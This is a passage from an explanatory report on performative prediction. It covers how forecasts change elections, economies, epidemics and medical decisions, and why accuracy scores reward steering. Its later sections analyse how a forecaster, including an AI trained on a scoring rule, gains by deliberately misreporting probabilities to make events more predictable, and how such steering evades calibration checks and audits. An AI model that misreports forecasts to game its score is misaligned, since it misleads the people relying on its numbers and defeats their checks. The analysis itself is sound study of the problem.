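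Morton and colleagues found the opposite in France, a bandwagon effect. Before the reform, the candidate who was ahead on the mainland also tended to do well in the western territories, but afterwards the relationship reversed. This result is much less reliable than the one on turnout, because the period after the reform includes only two elections, each with two rounds. The estimates also imply that, after the reform, each extra point of lead on the mainland went with a lead four points smaller in the territories, which is hard to believe as a general pattern. Voters in the territories may simply have liked the leading candidates less in those two elections.

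The exit polls are the clearest example of a large effect on behaviour with almost no effect on the outcome. If 11% of voters stay at home in territories with 1.5% of the electorate, the country loses fewer than two votes per thousand registered voters, and the mainland had nearly always decided who would become president by then.

The 2016 US presidential election is the most debated case. Forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a chance of between 70% and 99%, and she lost Michigan by 0.2%, Pennsylvania by 0.7% and Wisconsin by 0.8%. Over 30% of Democrats in a large national survey expected her to win comfortably. In the same survey series, going back to 1952, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. Westwood and colleagues conclude that the forecasts may have been an important factor. That is possible, but the conclusion depends on several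 steps, and the survey evidence is only a correlation. People with little interest in politics might both expect an easy win and fail to vote.

Forecasts could also have mattered without changing any voter's mind. James Comey, then director of the FBI, wrote to Congress shortly before the election that he was reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later said that he had felt it his duty to do this because he was certain she would win. The Obama administration's confidence in a Clinton victory was also reportedly one reason for its muted response to Russian interference. If a forecast affects the outcome by influencing one official, a study of turnout can't detect it. (It is also unclear how much of this confidence came from forecasts, as opposed to ordinary polls and conversations in Washington.)

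There seems to be no causal evidence of similar quality for the 2024 and 2026 US elections. Betting-market odds received wide attention in 2024, but they moved with polls and campaign news, so a voter who saw a candidate's odds rise had usually also heard the reason.

### Growth forecasts, central banks and option prices

Economic forecasts can affect the economy because households, companies and governments borrow and invest according to what they expect. But forecasters raise their estimates when they see good news, and that news also affects growth directly. To measure the forecasts' influence, researchers need forecasts that are too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the economy.

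The International Monetary Fund assigns a "mission chief" to each country, and some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others wherever they work. In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems used these assignments to isolate the part of a growth forecast that reflected the chief's temperament rather than the country's prospects. They found that over-optimistic forecasts made later recessions and fiscal problems more likely, apparently because governments and private borrowers took on too much debt.

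This looks like a forecast that slowly defeats itself. A prediction of high growth may look right for a year or two while people spend the borrowed money. The design is clever but has a gap, because an optimistic chief also advises the government. If that advice is more relaxed about debt, the damage may come from the advice rather than the published number.

The effect of central-bank forecasts is harder to isolate. A central bank that forecasts high inflation will usually raise interest rates to prevent it, and will often announce both on the same day. If inflation then stays low, the forecast may have changed people's expectations, the higher rates may have worked, or the forecast may have been wrong from the start. A bank might also publish a forecast that already accounts for its planned response, in which case low inflation would make the forecast look accurate. An experimenter can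 show a forecast to only some households, but because all households face the same inflation rate, this measures only the forecast's effect on beliefs and perhaps some spending decisions.

Option pricing is probably the most famous case of a model affecting what it describes. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a price fixed in advance. The Black–Scholes–Merton formula calculates what an option should cost from the current share price, how much that price fluctuates, and other inputs. If traders believe the formula, they buy options priced below its values and sell options priced above them, which pushes market prices towards those values.

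Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied this history in 2003. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, call that study the canonical demonstration that an economic model "made itself true" by shaping what traders did. They also describe three kinds of performativity that MacKenzie later distinguished. Performativity is "generic" if people use a model, "effective" if using it changes their behaviour, and "Barnesian" if that change makes the world more like the model.

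There is good evidence that traders used the formula and changed their behaviour because of it. The Barnesian claim, that this use moved prices closer to the formula, is harder to establish. There was no second options market where nobody knew the formula, and prices could also have moved closer to it because trading became cheaper and easier, which is what the formula assumes. The fit also did not last. After the stock-market crash of 1987, traders began to charge more for protection against large falls than the basic formula implied, and they have done so ever since.

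Large influence is more plausible for a market price than for an election. One voter's decision is a tiny part of the result, and another voter's may cancel it out. But a price consists of what people are willing to pay, so if enough traders act on a number, the price is likely to move towards it. However, the formula is not a forecast of an event, and its history does not give an estimate of influence as a response function.

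### Epidemics

The case that forecasts change outcomes seems very strong for epidemics, where an alarming forecast can prompt the measures that prove it wrong. But the Covid-19 example from Boeken and his co-authors is a thought experiment with no data.

It is hard to separate a forecast's effect from that of the events around it. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected very large numbers of deaths in Britain and the United States if nobody acted, and the British government tightened its policy within days. Many people credit the projection with the change, but ministers were also watching Italian hospitals fill up, cases rise at home, and other countries close down. The public saw the same news and could have stayed at home without any forecast or order. Measuring the forecast's effect would require knowing what Britain would have done that week without it.

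To show that a forecast changed the course of an epidemic, researchers need evidence that it changed people's contacts, beyond the effect of case counts, deaths and government orders, and that fewer contacts led to fewer infections. Good causal evidence for the first step seems to be missing. The second step is much better understood, because infectious diseases spread through contact. The later step is the more uncertain one in elections, where researchers have measured how voters react to information but struggle to say whether it changes who wins.

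Forecasters have mostly tried to avoid the problem. Boeken and colleagues point to a 2021 report by Johannes Bracher's team on short-term Covid-19 forecasts. The team expected the numbers over such short periods to be "largely unaffected by yet unknown changes in public health interventions".

This works because an epidemic has delays. Suppose that a region has 1,000 new cases a week, and that the number doubles every week unless people react. An alarming forecast comes out today, and people respond strongly enough to make cases halve every week instead. But it takes a week for them to change their behaviour and another week before the change shows up in test results:

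| Weeks from now | New cases if nobody reacts | New cases if people react |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 1,000 |

A forecast for the next two weeks is correct whether or not people react to it, because it describes the consequences of infections that have already happened or that nobody can now prevent. A forecast of 16,000 cases in week four is sixteen times too high if people react. Short horizons therefore keep a forecast's influence close to zero without anyone having to measure it. However, two weeks may not be enough time to train nurses or expand a hospital, which is what many people want a forecast for. The method also depends on a delay between people's reactions and their effect on the outcome, so it would not work for a bank run, where depositors can read a forecast in the morning and withdraw their money by lunchtime.

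### Where influence is visible

Forecasts seem to have negligible influence on the outcome when they arrive too late for people to change it much, even if people react strongly. Examples are the French exit polls, which came out after the mainland had voted, and one-week epidemic forecasts.

The most convincing measurements of influence on behaviour are for voter turnout. The estimated effects range from about one percentage point after a closer Swiss poll to about 11 when French voters already knew the winner. This is broadly what we would expect if people respond to how much uncertainty remains, so the French figure doesn't apply to a website that gives a candidate a 70% chance. It is less certain whether turnout effects change election results, and the Swiss and French studies disagree about which side benefits. The IMF study is the best evidence of an effect on a whole economy, subject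 to the caveat about policy advice.

Nobody has isolated the effect of forecasts on the overall result of a national election, or the effect of central-bank forecasts and long-range epidemic forecasts on the outcomes they predict. The small number of cases is only part of the problem. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that if a forecast is a fixed function of the data behind it, past records can't in general separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the data. An election model that turns polls into probabilities is close to this situation, because when its forecast rises, the polls have usually risen too, and voters can see both.

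The better studies all used something that varied the information people received without changing the underlying race or economy. In Geneva it was the release date of a poll, in the French territories a change of voting day, and at the IMF the temperament of the person assigned to each country. Epidemic forecasts rarely come with such variation. A health ministry could create it by adding random errors to its published forecasts, but would struggle to justify this to the people who acted on them.

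## What does a good accuracy record show if the forecasts influenced events?

Every forecast has two possible outcomes, one if the forecaster publishes it and one if the forecaster keeps it private. Each event happens only once, so a track record contains only one of these outcomes. For an influential forecaster, it is usually the one that follows publication.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 90% chance that some event will happen. There are four possibilities:

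| Outcome with publication | Outcome without publication | What the forecaster did | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | Event happens | Foresaw the event | 0.01 |
| Event happens | No event | Caused the event | 0.01 |
| No event | Event happens | Gave a successful warning | 0.81 |
| No event | No event | Raised a false alarm | 0.81 |

The second column is missing from the record. Without it, nobody can tell foresight from influence, or a successful warning from a false alarm.

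A correct forecast can also show foresight even if it influenced the outcome. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe a teacher who hears that a student will do well and gives her harder exercises. The student rises to the challenge and succeeds, but she would have found other motivation and succeeded without the forecast. The forecast still helped cause her success, just as a careless bonfire can cause a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one.

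A longer record doesn't show whether the forecasts influenced events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 banks an 80% chance of failing, and 80 of them fail. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.16. Perhaps the same 80 banks would have failed anyway, or perhaps only ten would have, and depositors who read the forecasts brought down the other 70. In the second case, the forecasts would have scored 0.58 if nobody had seen them, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Data on another thousand banks wouldn't show which case is true, because it would still include only outcomes that followed published forecasts.

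### The penalty on successful warnings

An agency whose 90% warning prevents an outbreak may have been exactly right about what would have happened if nobody had acted. But the more effective the preventive measures are, the worse the agency looks. If the chance of an outbreak without any measures really was 90%, and the measures prevent a share s of the outbreaks that would have happened, the agency's expected score is

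0.09 + 0.72s.

If the measures never work, the agency gets an excellent score of 0.09. The score worsens to 0.45 if they work half the time and to 0.81 if they always work.

Now suppose that a rival forecaster put the chance of an outbreak at 10%, and nobody acted on it. If the agency's warning leads people to prevent the outbreak, the rival gets a nearly perfect score of 0.01. Without the warning, the rival's expected score would have been 0.73. A government that chose its advisers by their scores would replace the agency with the rival and be unprepared for the next outbreak.

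The opposite mistake is to excuse every failed warning. A forecaster who constantly raises false alarms can always claim that people listened and prevented the disaster. Before the year 2000, for example, engineers warned that computers would misread the new date, and companies and governments spent heavily on repairs. There were few serious failures, and people still disagree about how many the repairs prevented. Evidence on this has to come from outside the forecaster's record, such as from places that did little to prepare.

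### Good calibration without any insight

Perdomo's randomising forecaster can stay calibrated however people respond. In the same paper, Perdomo gives an example of how little this can be worth. His Theorem 5.1 uses a forecaster with no information to distinguish one case from another, and this response function:

f(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most one half, and f(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above one half.

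The true probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast, so no single forecast is exactly right. The forecaster therefore tosses a coin and publishes either 50% or a slightly higher number, such as 50.1%. The true probability is 51% after a forecast of 50%, and 49.1% after a forecast of 50.1%.

Recall the bettors who test the forecaster by staking money on its errors. If a bettor stakes c(p) when the forecast is p, the average winnings per case are

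0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.501)).

A stake that varies continuously with the forecast is almost the same for two forecasts this close, and the forecaster can move them even closer together. The forecaster therefore passes every continuous calibration test, but its Brier score is about 0.25 and its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes.

A forecaster who always says 0% does far better, scoring 0.01, because the event then happens only 1% of the time. The table compares forecasters on the outcomes that follow their own forecasts and on those that follow a published forecast of 50%.

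| Published forecast | True probability | Score on its own outcomes | Score on the outcomes after a 50% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Always 30% | 31% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 50% or 50.1%, by coin toss | About 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 100% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.49 |

(Perdomo treats forecasts of 50% as the worst possible here. A constant forecast of 49% is very slightly worse, at 0.2501, but this doesn't affect his point.)

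Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a forecaster's score into learning and steering. Learning is how well the forecasts fit the outcomes that people already get, and steering is the change in score from changing those outcomes. If the public has been reading forecasts of 50% and switches to the forecaster who always says 0%, the learning part is 0.51 and the steering part is −0.50, for a total of 0.01, so all of this forecaster's success comes from making the event rare.

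Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such a setting has to steer outcomes. This has some merit, since people can plan better when an event has a 1% chance than a 50% chance. But the forecaster who always says 100% also scores 0.01, and the event then almost always happens. As with the bank-run forecasts of 10% and 90%, the score does not distinguish a good outcome from a terrible one. Nor has either constant forecaster shown any knowledge that would help it predict events it can't influence, and people usually consult a track record to find out whether a forecaster has such knowledge.

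A leaderboard makes this worse because it scores everyone on the same outcomes. Suppose the coin-tossing forecaster and the one who always says 0% answer the same questions. If the public follows the one who says 0%, that forecaster scores 0.01 and the coin-tosser scores 0.25. If the public follows the coin-tosser, the coin-tosser still scores 0.25, but the other scores 0.50. Whichever forecaster the public follows gets the better score, although neither knows anything about the individual cases.

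### Medical models that stay accurate while harming patients

Doctors face a version of this problem when they use a model's predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model can harm patients and still look accurate after a hospital starts using it.

Accuracy here means AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. For a model that predicts survival, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

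In their main example, which is hypothetical, a medical centre wants to reduce overtreatment among patients with end-stage cancer, so it gives radiotherapy only to those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit and keeps giving it to those who don't.

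Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones, and that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 50% for fast-growing tumours but makes no difference for slow-growing ones.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.55 |
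| After: only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model's AUC rises because more patients die. A calibration check would catch the problem at first, since the model predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But many hospitals would respond by retraining the model on the new data. The retrained model would correctly predict 20%, and its Brier score would improve from 0.245 to 0.20. Doctors would then see a well-calibrated model that gives patients with fast-growing tumours a low chance of survival, and they would keep withholding the treatment that could have helped.

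A model's accuracy can also fall because its forecasts helped people. Suppose doctors start giving a preventive drug to patients with a 30% risk of a heart attack, which halves their risk to 15%, while other patients stay at 10%. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might then abandon a policy that was helping its patients. In their setting, one can tell whether a change in AUC is good or bad only if one also knows whom doctors treated before and whether the predicted event is desirable.

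They also show that a model is useless for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it. If half of the patients with a predicted survival of 50% survived before doctors used the model, and half survived afterwards, using it did not change their survival rate.

These mathematical results show that, contrary to a common assumption, a hospital can't tell whether a model is helping just by checking that it is still accurate. They cover a simple case, in which the model adds one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and they don't establish how often real models harm patients.

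### Why self-fulfilling errors go unnoticed

King and Mertens argue that the particular trouble with self-fulfilling forecasts is that they hide mistakes by coming true. They imagine police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the forecasts essentially random, but nobody knows this.

Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. They record more crime there because more of them are looking for it, so the forecasts seem to work. Captain Rotation uses the forecasts only to divide the difficult patrols among her officers, without changing how many go to each area. She finds no more crime in the hotspots than elsewhere and realises that something is wrong. Captain Avoidance sends officers away from the hotspots to reduce their stress. They record less crime there, so she too has a reason to investigate. Only Captain Deployment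 trusts the system more afterwards, and she may start to rely on it for other decisions. If the data scientists train the next version on her crime figures, the random errors become part of the data.

The extra patrols changed how many crimes the police recorded, but may not have changed how many took place. King and Mertens make the same distinction for schools, where a teacher's high expectations might improve a student's work or only make the teacher mark it more generously. Either effect would improve the forecaster's record. A forecasting tournament could have a similar problem if the judges who decide whether an event happened had already seen the forecasts.

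If doctors withdraw life support because a test predicts that a patient in a coma will do badly, nobody learns whether the patient might have recovered. Every such case counts as a correct prediction, even if the test is poor. King and Mertens say that doctors should treat these cases as an absence of feedback, and that it would be a mistake to become more confident in the test because of them.

Their argument is strongest for forecasts that are simply true or false. Errors are easier to detect when forecasts are probabilities. For the earlier bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, a published forecast of 80% makes a run much more likely, but the probability is still only 58%. Over many similar banks, people would notice that the forecasts were too high. But a forecaster that learns from these errors may correct its forecasts until they reach the fixed point of 25%, which would remove the main evidence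 that it is influencing events.

King and Mertens accept that controlled studies can expose self-fulfilling forecasts by comparing cases where people used the forecasts with cases where they didn't. But they point out that people often want forecasts too urgently to wait for such a study. Checking past accuracy may then look like careful quality control, even though a self-fulfilling forecast is certain to pass that check.

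### What a forecast of "high risk" leaves out

Forecasts often affect outcomes by affecting a decision, such as whether to admit a patient to hospital. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, analyse such cases by considering what would happen to a person under each decision. Y¹ is the person's outcome if someone intervenes, Y⁰ is the outcome if nobody does, and D is 1 if someone intervenes and 0 otherwise. The outcome that actually occurs is

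Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D).

An ordinary forecast of Y is therefore partly a guess about what the decision-maker will do. This matters little to an outside bettor, but it can badly mislead the decision-maker.

One of their examples comes from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. A model predicted that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, which surprised the researchers because asthma is a lung disease. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which had kept their death rate low. The model was right about Y, but a doctor who read "low risk" as a reason to send asthmatic patients home would have put them in danger, since their Y⁰ was high. So even a record from before anyone used the forecasts can give false reassurance, because it reflects the decisions people were making at the time.

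Forecasts of long-term unemployment can produce the opposite problem. If an employment office reserves its best training courses for people with better prospects, workers a model labels "high risk" don't get the training and remain unemployed. The forecast comes true, and officials may conclude that nothing could have helped. In earlier work with Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers were less likely to get places on the most effective programmes, although they stood to benefit the most.

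"High risk" can mean that someone will do badly whatever anyone does, or that they will do badly unless someone intervenes. These claims support opposite decisions, but a single probability doesn't distinguish them. The distinction also explains why the penalty on warnings is a mistake. An agency that means "there will be an outbreak unless you act" is predicting Y⁰. If the government acts, the outcome is Y¹, so scoring the agency on it tests a claim the agency never made.

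### Is influence always a defect?

For many readers, it doesn't matter why a forecast is correct. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that people can rely on a fixed-point forecast when making decisions. A depositor who reads in a newspaper that her bank has a 90% chance of a run should probably move her money, even if the article caused most of that risk. She can't undo its publication, and her own withdrawal is too small to affect whether the run happens.

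But a regulator who could rescue the bank, or an editor deciding whether to print the forecast, needs to know what would happen if they acted differently. They can't learn that from a correct forecast of what will happen.

Zezulka and Genin also object that a correct forecast can require bad outcomes. Suppose doctors give asthmatic patients better care when the forecast risk of death is higher, so that the true risk is 20% minus the forecast, for forecasts up to 18%. The only correct forecast is 10%, and 10% of the patients would then die. A forecast of 18% would be wrong by 16 percentage points, but only 2% of the patients would die, which is eight fewer deaths per hundred patients.

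Perdomo argues that influencing events is often the purpose of forecasting. He calls this influence "a feature, not a bug", since people predict disease to cure it and poverty to relieve it. On this view, an agency that prevented an outbreak by forecasting it did its job, and its Brier score measures the wrong thing. One could instead score forecasters on whether the outcomes were good.

But a forecaster who chooses numbers for their effects gives readers a reason to distrust the numbers. In an invented example from Zezulka and Genin, modellers want to help more unemployed women in Graz, where caseworkers reserve the best courses for people at moderate risk. The modellers therefore label more women as moderate risk. This works until the caseworkers notice that the estimates have shifted. They suspect that the true risks are higher and start reserving places for people labelled low risk, who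 are more often men. The women then lose the places they had gained through the false labels.

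## Does scoring for accuracy reward a forecaster for steering events?

The modellers in the Graz example changed their forecasts because they wanted to help people. A forecaster that aims only to maximize its accuracy score can also have a reason to choose forecasts for their effects. In the biased-coin example, the best-scoring forecast was an exaggeration that made the coin easier to predict.

### Two ways to a better score

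Boeken and colleagues split the expected Brier score into two parts. If the published forecast is p and the true probability after publication is f, then

expected score = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The squared error, (p − f)², depends on how far the forecast is from the true probability. The other part, f(1 − f), depends on how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty, and even a forecaster who knows the true probability can't avoid it.

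A weather forecaster can reduce only the error in the forecast, because forecasting rain doesn't change how unpredictable it is. A forecaster who influences the outcome can also make it more predictable, but that goal conflicts with reducing the error.

Suppose an event has a fixed point at 70% and the forecast's influence is 0.3. Publishing 70% is honest and gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Publishing 71% raises the true probability to 70.3%, so the forecast is off by 0.7 points, which adds 0.00005 to the score once squared. But the event is now slightly more predictable, which lowers the score by 0.0012, about 25 times as much. A small exaggeration therefore improves the expected score, because squaring makes the penalty for a small error tiny.

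### How much exaggeration pays

To find the best exaggeration, take the linear response function f(p) = p* + a(p − p*), where p* is the fixed point and a is the influence. The expected Brier score multiplies out to f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p². Writing d for the exaggeration, p − p*, turns this into

p*(1 − p*) − a(2p* − 1)d + (1 − 2a)d².

The term p*(1 − p*) is the score for honesty. If the fixed point is above 50%, the middle term is what the forecaster gains by exaggerating, and the last term is what it loses. The gain is proportional to d and the loss to d², so a small enough exaggeration always comes out ahead. As long as the influence is below one half, the best exaggeration is

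d = a(2p* − 1) / (2 − 4a),

or whatever takes the forecast to 100%, if that is less.

The table applies this to a fixed point of 70%. The figures are this report's own calculations, but a formula in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the same best reports for influences below one half.

| Influence (a) | Best report | True probability after publication | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
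|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.25% | 0.0005 | 0.2090 | 0.2095 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.0110 | 0.1900 | 0.2010 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% | 0.0324 | 0.1476 | 0.1800 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 97% | 0.0009 | 0.0291 | 0.0300 |

At an influence of 0.3, the forecaster does best by publishing 85%, even though it knows that the true probability will then be 74.5%. Its expected score is 0.201, which is better than the 0.210 it would get at the honest fixed point. At 0.4, it does best by publishing 100%, even though the event then has an 18% chance of not happening. The misreport is smaller again at 0.9, but only because the public follows the forecast so closely that almost any forecast comes true.

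When a forecaster's influence is small, its gain from misreporting is roughly proportional to the square of that influence. A forecaster with an influence of 0.01 can improve its score by only about four millionths, so it has little reason to misreport. With an influence of 0.1, it can gain over a hundred times as much.

For events that are less likely than not, the pattern reverses, and the best report is below the fixed point. With a fixed point of 30%, the best report is 15%, which makes the true probability 25.5%. The honest forecast scores best only when the fixed point is exactly 50%, because a small push in either direction then makes almost no difference to how predictable the event is. Once the influence exceeds one half, the forecaster can score better even in that case by publishing 0% or 100%.

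### When confident forecasts make a race closer

The linear model assumes that people move events towards the forecast. Chan calls this "drift" and compares it with "reversion", where a confident forecast pushes the probability back towards 50%, for instance because a favourite's supporters stay at home. In Chan's model of reversion, a forecast of 50% has no effect, and a forecast of 0% or 100% makes the event's probability 50%.

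Suppose a candidate would have a 70% chance of winning if nobody reacted to the forecast. Under reversion, where a higher forecast lowers her chance, the fixed point at which the forecast matches her true chance is about 67.5%. But the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 64.8%, which makes the candidate's true chance 68.3%. The forecaster understates the favourite's chances to keep her supporters voting, which makes the race more predictable. So a forecaster that steers events doesn't necessarily look overconfident.

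Chan proves that under both kinds of reaction, no proper scoring rule makes it best to report the original probability, unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Under reversion, however, the original probability is a strange standard of honesty, because publishing a forecast of 70% would lower the true chance to 66.8%. A fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after it is published, is a better standard, but the report that scores best isn't a fixed point either.

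### Other scoring rules have the same problem

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule, whether the Brier score or another, solves this problem in general. A rule is strictly proper if only the honest report gets the best expected score when the forecast does not influence the outcome. For any such rule and any fixed point between 0% and 100%, they construct a response function under which another report scores better than the fixed point, even though the influence is below 1 and there is only one fixed point.

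The proof starts with an extreme case in which every forecast comes true exactly. Some forecasts still score better than the chosen fixed point because they make the event more predictable. The proof then weakens the public's response very slightly, so that only the chosen fixed point is still exactly correct. One of the better-scoring forecasts is now slightly wrong, but the error lowers its score by less than the added predictability raises it.

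Their Theorem 2 shows that this is the normal situation. For a smooth response function drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports of 0% and 100%. When the forecast is a single probability, the best report can be a fixed point only if the response is flat at exactly that point, or if the fixed point is the probability at which an honest forecast scores worst (50% under the Brier score).

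"Almost never honest" does not mean "badly wrong", however. A forecaster whose influence is one in a million would also misreport, but by too little for anyone to notice. Theorem 3 limits the size of the error. For a single probability it reads

|p − f(p)| ≤ influence × |G′(p)| / G″(p),

where G(p) is the expected score of a correct forecast of p, counted so that higher is better. G′(p) is the slope of G, which measures how much a correct forecaster gains when the event becomes more predictable. G″(p) is its curvature, which measures how heavily the rule penalises small misreports. Errors can therefore be large when the forecaster has a lot of influence, gains a lot from predictable events and pays little for misreporting.

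For the Brier score, the bound on the error is the influence times the distance between the report and 50%. In the example with an influence of 0.3 and a report of 85%, that is 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 points, exactly the gap between 85% and 74.5%. No report is more than 50 points from 50%, so the error cannot exceed half the influence. Theorem 4 also shows that the distance between the best report and the fixed point is at most this bound divided by one minus the influence. In the example, that is 10.5 / 0.7 = 15 points, which is again the exact distance.

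The logarithmic score does better on this measure. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and Oesterheld's group note that language models are trained on the same quantity with the sign reversed. The largest possible error is about 0.22 times the influence, less than half the Brier figure. With a fixed point of 70% and an influence of 0.4, the best report is about 85%, compared with 100% under the Brier score. A forecaster would never claim certainty, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

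But the logarithmic score isn't always the safer choice. Chan compared it with the Brier score and a third proper rule, the spherical score. Under drift, none of the three produced the most honest forecasts at every probability, and under reversion the logarithmic score did worst. Choosing the best rule requires knowing how the public will react, and the person asking for the forecast usually doesn't know that.

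### A simulation with five outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes to see how large the errors might be with more than two. They generated 1,000 linear response functions at random and searched for the report with the best expected Brier score under each. They excluded 52 functions for which the search took longer than two minutes, leaving 948.

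The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the published probabilities and the true ones, was 0.100. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven would produce about the same error. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.152, equivalent to nearly 11 points on each of two outcomes. Half the errors were below 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138. The errors correlated somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's location (0.41) than with the forecast's influence (0.31).

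These numbers come from a toy model, and they probably overstate the problem for most real forecasts. The line the researchers fitted to their results implies an average influence of about 0.56, and nobody has shown that a real forecast of an election or a recession has nearly that much influence. The model's responses to forecasts are also random, so a confident forecast of one outcome might make an unrelated outcome likely. Real reactions are presumably less arbitrary, though they needn't be linear.

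All these results also assume that the forecaster knows exactly how people will react and cares only about its expected score. They don't show whether training for accuracy would produce an AI like that. There is some evidence that people respond to flaws in a scoring system. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examined forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and found that people substantially inflated their probabilities for events that could happen early. Someone who bets on such an event may soon be proved right, while someone who bets against it has to wait. This evidence is observational and concerns a flaw that doesn't involve influencing outcomes, but it makes it harder to assume that forecasters would ignore an incentive to steer events.

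### Scoring rules that nearly restore honesty

Given the bound in Theorem 3, one possible remedy is a scoring rule that makes G′/G″ very small everywhere. Oesterheld's group show that an exponential rule, where G(p) is proportional to e^(Kp), can do this for events with two outcomes. The ratio is then 1/K at every probability, so the error is at most the influence divided by K.

If the influence is 0.3 and we want errors of at most one percentage point, K must be 30. For the event with a fixed point of 70%, the best report is then 71.4%, compared with 85% under the Brier score, and the true probability is 70.4%.

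The drawback is that some forecasts matter far more than others. With K = 30, the penalty for a one-point exaggeration is about 150 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. The penalty at 90% is 26 billion times the penalty at 10%. Oesterheld's group point out that it would be unrealistic to offer a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well in one range and badly in another.

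Theorem 6 shows that any rule that keeps errors this small must have stakes that vary exponentially, even for probabilities between a quarter and three quarters. Keeping G′/G″ small means that G′ must always grow quickly relative to its own size, and anything that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially, as money does with compound interest.

With three or more outcomes, even this remedy fails. According to Theorem 7, if we know only a limit on the influence of the public's response, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. The extra outcome gives the forecaster another direction in which to misreport.

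For example, suppose candidate A has a 70% chance of winning an election and candidates B and C have 15% each. If a forecast makes B look stronger and C weaker, voters who fear B rally behind A. Each point that the forecaster moves from C to B raises A's true chance by 0.3 points and lowers B's and C's by 0.15 points each. If the forecaster publishes 73% for A, 23.5% for B and 3.5% for C, the forecast is exactly right about A but ten points off for both B and C, whose true chances are now 13.5% each. The forecaster's expected Brier score, summed over the three candidates, still improves from 0.465 to 0.451.

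A rule could penalise this particular misreport more heavily. The theorem shows that no rule can do so adequately in every direction and at every point. But the proof guarantees only a small unavoidable error. For small influences it works out at about 0.013 times the influence, so the theorem rules out near-perfect honesty without showing that large errors are inevitable. (Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for conditional forecasts, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) tries to get round such results by using several forecasters at once.)

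Chan instead proposes auditing forecasters and penalising those who misreport. Suppose the expected penalty equals the squared gap between the report and the honest forecast. In the 70% example with an influence of 0.3, this lowers the best report from 85% to 74.3%. A penalty ten times as large lowers it to 70.6%, but no finite penalty lowers it to exactly 70%. To achieve that, Chan suggests paying forecasters a fixed fee and relying entirely on the audit.

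This might work for a bank analyst, since a court can demand internal documents that show what the analyst believed, but it is less clear how it would work for an AI system. Chan admits that nobody knows how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm, and that a misreport may look as plausible as the truth. An auditor who could reliably measure the gap between the two from the outside would have little need for the forecaster.

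### Why calibration checks catch only some steering

A calibration check can reveal misreporting. If events forecast at 85% happen 74.5% of the time, about a hundred forecasts are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. At an influence of 0.1, the gap is only 2.25 points, and the check needs about 1,650 forecasts. It has to examine high and low forecasts separately, because exaggerations in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall average. Even then, it can't distinguish a forecaster that exaggerates to steer events from one that is overconfident.

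A calibration check can't show that a forecaster chose among several correct forecasts to improve its score. In the bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each have been correct, so a forecaster that always chose 90% for such banks would appear perfectly calibrated.

At a fixed point, the expected Brier score depends only on how unpredictable the outcome is, so fixed points farther from 50% score better, as they did with this bank. A similar result holds for every strictly proper rule. Because G is a bowl-shaped curve, a fixed point between two others, like the 60% forecast, must lie below at least one of them on the curve and so never scores best.

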